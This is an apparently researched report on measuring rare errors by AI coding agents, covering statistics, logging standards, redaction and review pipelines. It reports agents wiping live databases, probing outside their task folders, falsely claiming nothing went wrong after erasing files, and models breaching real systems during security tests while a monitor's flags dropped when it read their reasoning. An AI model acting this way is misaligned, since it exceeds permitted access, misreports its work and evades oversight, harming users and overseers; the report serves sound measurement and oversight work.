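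Drug safety has the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. Regulators advise companies to use the rule of three for these and not to calculate frequencies from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A count of zero is weaker evidence if the search could have missed cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If a method finds only half of agents' errors, it takes 600,000 apparently clean sessions to support the same bound of 1 in 100,000.

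When AI developers report a result of zero, it is often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several companies' evaluations. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts. The rule of three requires independent trials from the kind of use in question, so using any of these numbers as *N* would be a mistake.

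### When errors cluster

The formulas above assume that sessions are independent, but errors tend to cluster by user, project or set-up. Tang and colleagues found that a session had an episode of pushback 51.9% of the time when the previous session in the same project had one, and 33.6% of the time when it did not.

Jiang and Colditz report a more extreme case. They gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 tasks and recorded "probing", such as searching outside the task folder or trying something the system blocked. On average, agents probed in 18% of tasks. If every agent had been equally likely to probe on every task, the session-risk formula predicts that 97% of them would have probed at least once. Only 36% did, and they probed in about half of their tasks, so the 18% average describes hardly any of the agents well.

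Suppose that a million real sessions contain 20 database deletions, and that ten of them came from one user whose test script points at a live system. The rate is 1 in 50,000 with that user and about 1 in 100,000 without. The higher rate describes the harm done, but the lower one is a better estimate of the risk to other users. The 20 deletions came from only 11 users, so they carry less information than 20 independent errors would.

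*Applying the compound Poisson process model*, a paper on injury deaths, uses a model suited to cases that arrive in bunches. The standard error of the count in that model is the square root of the sum of the squared bunch sizes. For one bunch of 10 errors and 10 single errors, that is √(10² + 10 × 1²), or 10.5, which is more than twice the standard error of √20, or 4.5, for 20 independent errors.

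Analysts can also resample whole users or sources instead of single cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for 336 public records of incidents in which an agent acted. Real harm occurred in 24% of them, with an interval of 20% to 29% if the records are independent. Resampling records from the same website together widens the interval to 15% to 38%, which is about as uncertain as a sample of 50 independent records. One website supplied 75 of the records, and none of those involved real harm. A rate calculated from logs needs the same treatment, and its publisher should also report how many users the errors came from and how many came from the user with the most.

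### Weighting a sample to the whole population

Samples rarely match the population of users. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from a single code repository, which belongs to the company that makes the logging tool. If the researchers know how common each kind of use is in the whole population, they can correct for this:

Population rate = sum over groups of (share of all use × error rate in the group).

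Suppose that 2% of all sessions have access to a live system, but researchers make them half of their sample because errors there are more serious. They find an error rate of 1 in 200 with access and 1 in 20,000 without. The raw rate in the sample is about 1 in 400. Weighting each group by its share of all sessions gives 2% × 1/200 + 98% × 1/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. Oversampling dangerous sessions is a good way to find more errors, provided that researchers apply these weights when they estimate the overall rate.

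Weighting cannot correct for types of use that the sample omits. SWE-chat has no private company code, and it misses sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, because the tool saves a log only when the user saves some code. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much the abandoned sessions could lower their average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If these sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. An error rate needs a similar range of assumptions, since users may well abandon a session because the agent broke something.

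### Frequency and expected loss

A rate treats every error above the severity cut-off alike. Expected loss adds up the size of the damage:

Expected loss per session = sum over types of error of (rate × average loss).

A hypothetical agent overwrites a scratch file once in 1,000 sessions, which costs $5, and destroys a company's database once in a million sessions, which costs $500,000. On average, the overwritten files cost half a cent per session and the destroyed databases cost 50 cents. Destroyed databases are 1,000 times rarer but account for 99% of the total cost. An update that halved the number of overwritten files would cut the error rate almost in half but reduce the total cost by only about 0.5%.

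Frequency is still easier to measure than average loss, because a few extreme cases account for most of the loss and a sample may contain none of them. Even if no database is deleted in 300,000 sessions, the true rate of deletion could be 1 in 100,000. If each deletion caused a $500,000 loss, the expected loss would be $5 per session, ten times the figure in the example. This is another reason to publish the rate at each level of severity, so that users can apply their own costs.

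### Comparing models and people

Developers may give their riskiest work to the model they trust most, which can make a safer model look worse. Suppose model A makes an error in 1 in 1,000 sessions with access to a live system and 1 in 100,000 without it, while model B makes errors twice as often in both settings. If 20% of A's sessions have such access but only 2% of B's do, A's overall rate is about 1 in 4,800 and B's is about 1 in 16,800. A's overall rate is therefore about 3.5 times B's, although A is half as likely to make an error in either setting.

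Two models given identical tasks may not have the same opportunities to err. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Kimi K2.5 showed the unwanted behaviour for the "authority" hazard in 39% of all runs, and Qwen3 235B in 34%. But Kimi read the planted cue in 70% of its runs and Qwen in only 55%. Among runs in which the model read the cue, Qwen's rate was slightly higher, at 56% to Kimi's 54%. Both comparisons are useful, since reading more files is part of how Kimi works, but only the second isolates how the models behave once they have read the cue.

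Researchers studying real use can match similar sessions after the fact. Anthropic compared novice and expert users of Claude Code within the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group. A comparison of error rates should also match permissions and session length. However, matching leaves fewer errors in each group. Even without matching, researchers need about 235,000 independent sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000.

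A fair comparison with human developers, who may also delete databases, would give people and agents the same tasks, the same access and the same chance of being caught. If researchers reviewed every command an agent ran but learned of human mistakes only through outages, the agent would look worse. Car safety researchers can at least use miles driven for both human and automated drivers, but software work has no such common unit. Hours are unsuitable because an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a day.

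## What agent logs record and what they leave out

The numerator and denominator of an error rate both depend on what the logs contain. Many logs omit the text of commands by default. Even a complete trace of what the agent did may not show the resulting damage.

### One destructive command in a trace

In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, the command that wipes the live records is an ordinary test run, so the error is hard to spot in a log. The table imagines the same error in a Claude Code session at a company that has turned on the product's monitoring. It shows what Claude Code would send to the company's own log store, based on the list in Anthropic's monitoring guide.

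| Step | What happens | In the log by default | With all content options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | Fix a bug and leave live data alone | Length of the message | Full text |
| Model output | A plan to run the tests | Length, model, token counts | Text, without the model's reasoning |
| Tool call | Run the test suite | Tool name, size of the input | The command |
| Permission decision | Accepted under an earlier rule | "Accept", source "config" | The same |
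| Result | All tests pass | Success, duration, size | Output, up to 60 KB |
| Effect on the system | 1,206 live records deleted | Nothing | Nothing |
| Final report | The bug is fixed | Length of the message | Text, up to 60 KB |

With the default settings, the log of this session looks like that of any other in which a command ran successfully. If the log included all the content, a reviewer would see a test run that passed, but could tell that it had wiped live data only if the agent had also opened the file that names the database or the tests had printed a warning.

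Searching the log for errors wouldn't help, because telemetry records an "error" only when an operation fails, and this operation succeeded. Failed commands can also leave less evidence than successful ones. Claude Code, for example, saves a tool's output only when the call returns normally, so if a script deletes one table and then crashes, the log may hold an error message but no output.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

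Claude Code exports its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for data about how software runs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to the fields that describe model calls and tool calls, so one program can read logs from several products.

The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. Each span has its own identifier and usually that of the parent span that started it, which links the spans into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) shows the tree for a request to VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and the spans below it each cover one model call or tool call.

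A log can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions without recording any of the commands an agent ran. The April 2026 text of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation for every tool-call span, plus an error type if the call failed. The tool's name and the call's identifier are recommended, and the arguments and the result are opt-in. For the agent's run, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the name of the model's provider, as well as the model, the agent's version and a conversation identifier when these are available. The messages are again opt-in.

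OpenTelemetry's default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and may contain secrets. For live products that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) judged that the core concepts had settled but that field names might still change. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article by Boyu Wang (2026) for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that they had no official release by 21 August. By then, OpenTelemetry had added spans for planning and workflows, and recording content was still opt-in.

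Changes in what a product logs can look like changes in behaviour. When a permission prompt failed, Claude Code used to record that the user had rejected the action. Since version 2.1.216, it has recorded an automatic decision instead. A company that upgraded could see fewer rejections even though its developers were making the same choices as before. Anyone comparing rates over time should save the product version and the logging conventions version with each trace.

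### What other products log

Products export different kinds of records. As of May 2026, VS Code Copilot exported traces, individual events and running totals. OpenAI's Codex exported events and totals for model requests, tool calls and sessions. Claude Code exports events and totals, and its tracing is a test feature that is off by default.

Some products record permission decisions, which the conventions have no field for. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, logs whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already given permission for it to run automatically, according to Anthropic's support page. TrueForge, TrueFoundry's open-source program for running agents, also produces events for approvals and groups its events into turns and sessions.

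Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session, and the events it exports include identifiers that match entries in the transcript. But the transcript's format is internal and changes between versions, so Anthropic warns that any release can break a program that matches events to transcript entries.

### Testing the logs against the record of an error

The next table lists the information a reviewer needs to make a minimal record of an error and to calculate the error rate, and compares it with the standard fields and Claude Code's fullest logs.

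| Needed | OpenTelemetry's conventions | Claude Code with all content on | How to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Opt-in | Yes, though long inputs may be cut | Record the full content |
| Test or production target | No field | Only if a command or output names it | Labels from the system that holds the data |
| User's authorization | Request is opt-in; no field for approval | Request, decision and a broad source | Record the exact rule and when the user made it |
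| State before and after | No field | Only what the agent happened to read | Snapshots |
| Loss and later outcome | No field | No | Backups, reverts, bills, complaints |
| Report to the user | Opt-in | Yes, up to 60 KB | Record the full content |
| Links between subagents | Parent links | Yes, within the product | Pass the trace identifier to other programs |
| Use that nobody logged | No field | No | Invoices from the model's provider |

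Authorization is the most important gap that better logging could narrow. The conventions identify the agent but have no field for who authorized it, as the software company TinyFish points out in a commentary. They also have no field for whether a person or a policy allowed a tool call. Claude Code records a decision and its source, but the source "config" covers company policy, project settings, the current permission mode, earlier choices by the user, and tools that Claude Code treats as safe. The log doesn't show which applied. If a user clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a test command on Monday, and the same command wipes a live database on Friday, the log lists the source of Friday's decision as "config".

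Recording the exact rule would fix that, but it wouldn't show what the user understood. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt might show only *python3 setup.py*, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. An approval click is good evidence that the user permitted the command, but it only weakly suggests that they permitted its effects.

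A full transcript can also mislead a reviewer about what the agent had been told. When a session gets long, the product replaces older messages with a summary, and the model may no longer receive an earlier instruction. Zhong and colleagues found this in 28 reports. The instruction is still in the saved conversation, so a reviewer might conclude that the agent ignored it. Claude Code logs the time of each summary and can save the full request it sent to the model, so a reviewer can check whether the request included the instruction.

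The label for the target has to come from the database or the credential. Labelling the machine where the agent runs is not enough, because an agent on a developer's laptop can reach a production database. The agent's own description of the target is not enough either, because an agent that acts on the wrong target has often misidentified it.

An agent's log also can't contain an outcome that nobody discovered until after the session. Among the damage reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, most of which involved an agent silently leaking a password or key. The shares of users who notice late or not at all are probably higher in ordinary use, because people don't report damage they haven't noticed. Logs can make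 later checks easier. For example, Claude Code can record the identifier of each change it saves to Git, which an analyst can use to find out whether someone reverted the change a month later.

Agents often hand part of a job to subagents, and a subagent's error is hard to judge without the original request. Claude Code places a subagent's spans under the tool call that started it. When tracing is on, it also passes a trace identifier to the commands it runs, but only programs written to use the identifier will do so. The link between the two agents' logs may therefore be lost if an agent starts another company's agent from the command line.

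Unlogged sessions are missing from both the error count and the total used to calculate the error rate. A developer or a project's settings file can turn off Claude Code's exports unless the company has locked the setting. If the script that supplies the login for the log store fails, nothing from that session arrives. Settings on employees' laptops don't apply to sessions that run in the cloud.

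An invoice might reveal these missing sessions, but more detailed logs would not. If the provider billed for 10 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) and the logs account for 8 billion, 20% of the tokens are missing from the logs. The share of sessions missing could be quite different. Claude Code's session count also needs correcting, because it goes up when someone resumes a session or opens the product's dashboard.

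### Records kept outside the agent

Outside records matter most when the agent's account is wrong. Zhong and colleagues studied publicly reported cases in which agents caused damage. Among the cases where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false statements in 11%. In one case, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

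Version control is the most common outside record for code, but it has large gaps. Git covers only the files a developer chooses to track, usually not passwords or large data files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as happened in the September 2026 case. A copy on a server where the agent lacks permission to rewrite history is much better evidence. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can save snapshots of a whole directory tree. These snapshots are good for restoring lost files, but they mix the agent's changes with everyone else's and don't show which command made them.

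Zhong and colleagues propose a file system built for agents, called YoloFS, that closes this gap. It sits between the agent and the real disk and works as follows:

1. When a command creates or changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone.
2. It adds a line to a journal for each file created, replaced, deleted or renamed, with a reference to what was there before.
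3. After each command, it adds a marker to the journal and saves a snapshot. The lines between two markers are the effects of one command, whichever program or script made the changes.
4. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either applies them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can do neither.

If the clean-up script from September 2026 had run on such a system, the journal would have listed its 48,218 deletions outside the test copy, and the original files would still have been on the disk. (YoloFS runs on Linux, and that accident happened on Windows.) The journal records the state before and after each command, which the agent's trace lacks.

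In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect these changes noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit its goal, but they still awaited the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS. The 11 tasks are too few to predict how often agents would catch their own mistakes in real use. The journal is still useful for measurement, but it covers only files and would not have shown the records deleted from a remote database.

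A database's audit log can fill that gap by recording which account ran which statement and when. Cloud providers keep similar logs of requests to create, change or delete resources, and websites log what visitors do. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, investigators could use the hosting company's log to confirm that the storage volume was deleted, without relying on anything the agent wrote.

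These logs usually don't show what the user asked for, or whether a person or an agent made the request. If the agent uses a developer's password, the entry shows the developer's name. Companies can distinguish agents from people by giving each agent its own account and attaching the session's identifier to its requests. They also have to check what their logs cover, because some actions aren't recorded by default. Amazon's CloudTrail, for instance, records the deletion of a database server by default, but records the deletion of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on.

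### Sampling

Full traces take up a lot of storage, so companies often keep only a random sample. If a million sessions contain 20 errors, a 1% sample will contain 0.2 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Multiplying the sample's count by 100 gives the right answer on average, but any single estimate will be either zero or at least 100.

A better method is to keep every suspicious trace and a random sample of the rest. The software has to make this choice after the work has finished. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry lists only one field to set at the start of a span for use in sampling, the type of operation, which doesn't distinguish a deletion from a harmless command. The usual practice of keeping traces with failures would also miss commands that ran successfully but did damage.

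Suppose a rule flags 5,000 of the million sessions, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The company keeps all the flagged sessions and a random 1% of the other 995,000, for a total of 14,950 traces. Dividing 15 by 14,950 would give an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, 50 times too high. The correct method is to count each error in the flagged group once and each error in the random sample 100 times.

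The random group will probably contain none of the five errors that the rule missed. By the rule of three, an error-free sample of 9,950 sessions is consistent with up to about 300 errors among the unflagged sessions. The company could therefore report between 15 and about 315 errors per million sessions, whereas without the random group it would have no upper limit to report.

Sampling should also keep whole sessions together. Claude Code normally starts a new OpenTelemetry trace with each user prompt, so a typical session of four turns produces four traces. If the software keeps each trace with an independent 1% chance, it will keep all four in only one of every 100 million such sessions. A reviewer needs all of them, because the request, the deletion and the user's complaint may be in different turns. Sampling by session identifier keeps or drops all of a session's traces together. If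 the company also counts every session separately, which takes hardly any storage, the denominator of the error rate doesn't depend on sampling.

### Retention and the EU AI Act

Some errors come to light only after companies have deleted the logs. The developer whose agent set up an oversized cloud database discovered the cost six months later. If the company running the agent had deleted traces after 30 days, nobody could have checked what the developer had asked for. Keeping flagged traces for longer helps only with errors that looked suspicious at the time. For other errors, a small index of session identifiers, saved code changes and created resources could at least link the damage to a session.

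The EU AI Act requires both the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organization that uses it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, but not ordinary coding agents. High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

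The Act doesn't list the fields that a log must contain for most high-risk systems. It does require that people can oversee these systems, but TinyFish notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no event type for human approval. A company could therefore adopt the conventions in full and still have no standard record that anyone approved an action.

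## Credentials, private code and personal data in agent logs

Logging full commands and outputs would supply much of the information missing from agent logs, but it also records passwords, private code and other people's data. Companies therefore delete parts of their logs, restrict who can read them, or publish only totals. Each of these protections limits which errors a researcher can count.

### How sensitive data enters a trace

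Whatever an agent reads usually ends up in its trace. If it opens a settings file to find out why a login fails, the trace contains any password in that file. A query on a customer table adds names and addresses, and a screenshot adds whatever else was visible on the screen.

Some secrets end up in agent records in less obvious ways. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line contained an access key as a fallback value, so the key went into the trace and stayed there for later turns. Programs also print secrets in their output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 1,371 credential problems in 437 agent add-ons, and 73.5% of them involved console logs, debug messages or similar output. Permission records can hold secrets too. When a developer tells Claude Code to always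 allow a command, it saves the command, including any password the command contains, in a hidden file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

### Why a trace is harder to share than a chat

People can keep a secret out of a chat by not typing it, but they may not know which files an agent opened, and so which secrets are in its log. If the log contains a working credential, anyone who reads it can use that credential to get into the system, including data that the agent never touched.

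People often publish credentials without noticing. Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. It found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). An agent's log may also contain the records of customers who never used the agent, and the developer can't consent on their behalf.

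An investigator may still need the sensitive text. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a test in which a user told an assistant not to share a confidential reference with external services, and the assistant then included it in a web request. A second model received the whole saved conversation, including the reference, and judged the action unauthorized. Its report listed the events but blacked out the reference. A company could measure errors the same way, by having a model review complete logs and releasing only the findings.

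### How much redaction misses

The simplest protection is to record no content, which is the default in many products, but the logs then provide only the denominator of an error rate, not the count of errors. Redaction removes only the sensitive parts of a trace. It can fail in two ways, which *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) calls leaks (a sensitive value stays in) and over-redaction (harmless material is removed).

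Pattern-based tools search for strings that look like known types of key. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine of them on 818 code repositories. Gitleaks found 88% of the secrets, the most of any tool, but only 46% of its alerts were correct. TruffleHog found 52%. At these rates, if a set of agent traces contained 1,000 secrets, Gitleaks would miss 120 and TruffleHog 480.

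Traces may be harder to clean than source code, because detection can depend on the characters around a secret. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested one scanner that found almost every credential in ten ordinary contexts but only 52% of those that ended in a hyphen. Another scanner, Gitleaks, missed most types of credential entirely when the character after the credential was not on a built-in list. Command output can put a key in places these rules were not designed for, such as a list of running programs. The miss rate in real traces is unknown, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks for leaks under realistic development conditions.

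People who know their own secrets can search for the exact values instead. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Claude Code transcripts before publication and also looks for common encoded forms of each key. A company could check traces against its own list of passwords, though this would miss customers' passwords.

Names are harder to find because they have no fixed pattern. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested redaction tools on real US police reports. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, missed at least one name in 71.3% of them, compared with 66.6% for OpenAI's Privacy Filter and 22.8% for GABRIEL, a tool running GPT-5.4. The researchers' own tool, built for these reports, left a name or a mention of race or skin colour in 3.3%. Police reports are full of names, so the share of coding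 traces with a miss is probably lower. The prosecutors' offices that use the researchers' tool reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports, about a fifth of the 3.3% found by systematic search, so user complaints are evidently a poor way to measure leaks.

Baumann and colleagues cleaned SWE-chat with Presidio and TruffleHog and left out all images. Some names and keys probably remain, although the developers had already made these logs public.

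A language model used for redaction may also alter text that it should copy. Walia and colleagues' tool rejects a result if more than about 10% of the characters differ from the original, apart from the intended redactions. That limit is too loose for an agent trace, where one changed character can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. SlotGuard's optional model avoids this problem because it only suggests which words to hide, and ordinary software checks that those words occur in the text before replacing them.

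### When redaction removes the error

Suppose a user asks an agent to reset the test database, and the agent deletes all the data in the live one. The only evidence of the mistake is the database address in the command. The table shows what a reviewer could conclude from five versions of the trace.

| Version | Address in the trace | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | admin:Tq7x@orders-prod | The agent wiped the live database |
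| Password removed | admin:[SECRET]@orders-prod | The same |
| Address removed | [REDACTED] | The agent wiped some database |
| Consistent token | [DATABASE_2] | Wrong database, if the test one appears elsewhere as [DATABASE_1] |
| Token with a label | [DATABASE_2, production] | The agent wiped a live database |

Removing only the password would be enough here, but addresses often contain the name of a customer or a secret project. If 100 traces contain such a command and ten of them hit a live database, a reviewer who can't see the addresses can only say that the number is between 0 and 100. A judge may also guess what was removed, so redaction can create false errors as well as hide real ones. Tang and colleagues found that their first-pass model sometimes blamed the agent based on context that was missing from the log.

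Replacing a value with the same token throughout a session avoids much of this loss. SlotGuard, for instance, turns the path */Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf* into *[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf*, which still shows that the file is a legal document in PDF format. In Xia and Park's test of 200 agent tasks, four models completed 93.5% to 100% with the original text, 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard, and 2.5% when generic labels replaced the sensitive values. Human reviewers need different information from a trace than agents do, but generic labels would probably also remove much of what they need.

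In 200 artificial sessions with 852 planted credentials, a token system simpler than SlotGuard left 23.5% of the credentials recoverable, including at least one in every session. SlotGuard leaked none, but real logs probably contain secrets in forms that the researchers didn't plant.

SlotGuard also changes its identifiers from session to session, so an analyst might not know whether ten deletions affected ten databases or the same one ten times. Using the same identifiers for a whole study would fix this but make it easier to link a person's sessions. The "production" label is safer to keep because it doesn't identify the database's owner, but the company has to add it before redaction.

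### Donated traces and consent bias

Researchers can also ask developers for their traces. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) paid participants £11 for a study based on their own coding sessions. The study's website removed passwords, user names and email addresses before upload, participants could withdraw, and the researchers promised never to publish the data. These terms protect participants, but other researchers can't check the labels without the data. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark from the freelancing company Upwork based on real client jobs, replaces the clients' business records with invented ones. Other researchers can rerun its tasks, but results on invented tasks can't show how often errors happen in real work.

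Donors are not a random sample of users. Many live databases and payment systems belong to private companies, whose code is missing from SWE-chat. The security firm GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times more likely than public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, according to SC Media. Agents in private projects may therefore have more ways to reach systems they shouldn't. But companies may restrict agents' permissions and keep better backups, so the error rate in private projects could be higher or lower than in public ones.

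Consent can also depend on what happened in the session. Suppose developers donate 10% of ordinary sessions but only 2% of those in which the agent destroyed customer data. The rate of such errors in the donated sessions will be about a fifth of the true rate. Weighting by type of company or project doesn't correct this, because the missing sessions differ from the donated ones within each type. Correcting it requires the error rate in the sessions developers declined to donate, which usually only the company running the agent could find out.

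### Counting inside the company

A company can analyse its own logs without releasing them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
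3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, based on a sample of the answers.
5. A third model checks the summaries and removes any group that reveals private information.
6. Analysts browse the groups and their sizes but never see the conversations.

The system recovered the correct topics with 94% accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations. No private information remained in the final groups in a test on 5,000 real conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

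The minimum group size makes rare errors hard to measure. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. In a sample of 250,000 sessions, that would hide any error that occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000. Tang and colleagues' rate of hard-to-reverse damage, 1 in 1,870, would produce about 134 cases, enough to form one group. If the system split them evenly into four groups, each would have about 33 cases and all four would be hidden. Anthropic merges some small groups, which keeps the cases but mixes different kinds of error.

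Group sizes are also unreliable as counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against using them to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and a model told to name a problem in every conversation will report one even when nothing went wrong. The appendix recommends measuring prevalence with questions that have fixed answers, including "n/a". "Did the agent delete anything the user had not asked it to delete?" would be a suitable question. The model's accuracy on it would need separate testing, because the published accuracy figures cover topics, not judgments about the model's behaviour.

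Such testing is difficult when nobody may read the conversations. In its February 2026 study of tool calls, Anthropic could not inspect the data by hand. Under these rules, if a classifier mistakes a harmless deletion for a destructive one, the mistake stays in the count.

Researchers also dispute how well the system protects privacy. Annamalai and colleagues ran a local copy on artificial medical conversations and showed that an outsider who could add conversations to the data could extract private facts from the published summaries. Anthropic considers the attack impractical because the outsider would not know the sampling period or the research question in advance. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with data from a later study, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't adequately rule out their attack.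 Calculating an error rate requires only yes-or-no totals, which could reveal much less than written summaries.

### Differential privacy for a rare count

Differential privacy replaces case-by-case judgment with a mathematical guarantee. The publisher adds random noise to each number, so that including or excluding any one user changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and requires more noise. If each user can add at most one event to a count, noise from a Laplace distribution is sufficient, with

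Standard deviation = √2 ÷ ε.

With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage that Tang and colleagues found came from 11 different users, the published total would fall between 8 and 14 in 95% of releases. Even without the noise, chance variation gives a count of 11 an interval from 5.5 to 19.7, so the noise adds little uncertainty.

If the publisher splits the same 11 episodes over 20 categories, the average count falls to 0.55, but the noise added to each count still has a standard deviation of 1.4 because each user still affects only one category. At least nine categories are empty, and each of these has an 18% chance of showing a count above 1, so a reader could not tell which categories of damage were real.

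With a limit of one event per user, the total measures how many users were affected rather than how many errors occurred. Ten of the 20 database deletions in the earlier example came from a single user, so the count under this limit would be 11. Allowing ten events per user would keep all 20 but raise the standard deviation to 14. Publishing more often also adds noise. If a company wants ε to total 1 over a year of monthly reports, each report gets a twelfth of that, and the standard deviation rises to 17 even with one event per user. For errors this rare, one yearly total with very few categories is better.

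Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy, because it is hard to apply to written summaries. A simple count of errors doesn't present that difficulty.

### Access for outside researchers

AI companies have reasons not to share even anonymized data. Tamkin and colleagues mention the sensitive personal and business information that users share, and the risk that competitors could learn about a company's customers. Customers have similar worries. Leaders at one developer's company had at first discouraged outside AI tools for fear of leaks. The developer, interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), said that "the models aren't really transparent about how they will use it."

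Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that researchers don't want to depend on companies' analyses, which often answer the companies' own questions. The public datasets researchers can use instead skew towards casual use. Companies also have a conflict of interest in reporting error rates, because publishing a high rate may lose them customers.

In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran its system on its own servers and gave them only totals and summaries. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and content that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say over the findings. It removed or edited less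 than 5% of the groups in each study's results.

This arrangement would not yet produce a reliable error rate. It excluded business accounts and customers who access Anthropic's models through their own software, and the coding sessions came only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The researchers also had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude data. SWE-chat would be better for testing questions about agents' errors, since its sessions are public and include tool calls.

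Outside reviewers could also read a random sample of complete traces on the company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the counts. They would need to see flagged and unflagged sessions to estimate how many errors the company's classifier flags incorrectly and how many it misses. Business customers would have to agree to have their sessions included. Without those sessions, the sample would leave out many of the live systems where an error does the most damage.

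## Finding rare errors in large numbers of logs

A company with complete logs and permission to analyse them still has to find the errors. If one session in 10,000 contains an error and a reviewer needs ten minutes per session, finding one by reading at random takes about 1,700 hours. Companies and researchers therefore usually search in stages:

1. A cheap filter goes through every trace and discards most of them. It can be a list of search terms or a small, fast model.
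2. A judge, usually a larger language model with written rules, reads what is left and flags the apparent errors.
3. A second model argues the opposite case for each flag, that the agent did nothing wrong. If that case is stronger, the pipeline drops the flag.
4. People read a sample of the results.

### What each stage can lose

A filter misses errors that look like ordinary work. A search for deletion commands would miss the rebuilt Replit case, in which a routine test run wiped the live records. Filters also miss errors in the actions they exempt. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks risky actions, but it doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder because developers can review them with version control. That makes sense for a safeguard, but an error count based on the classifier's flags would leave out an agent that overwrote a day's uncommitted work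 in that folder.

A judge's accuracy depends on which parts of the trace it reads. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tested one of the company's monitors on the transcripts of three of these incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

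Removing the reasoning can also hide an error. In another of the incidents, the monitor probably flagged the harm only because the model had noticed and described it. It may be best to run the judge both with and without the reasoning and keep anything it flags either time, though this would produce more false alarms.

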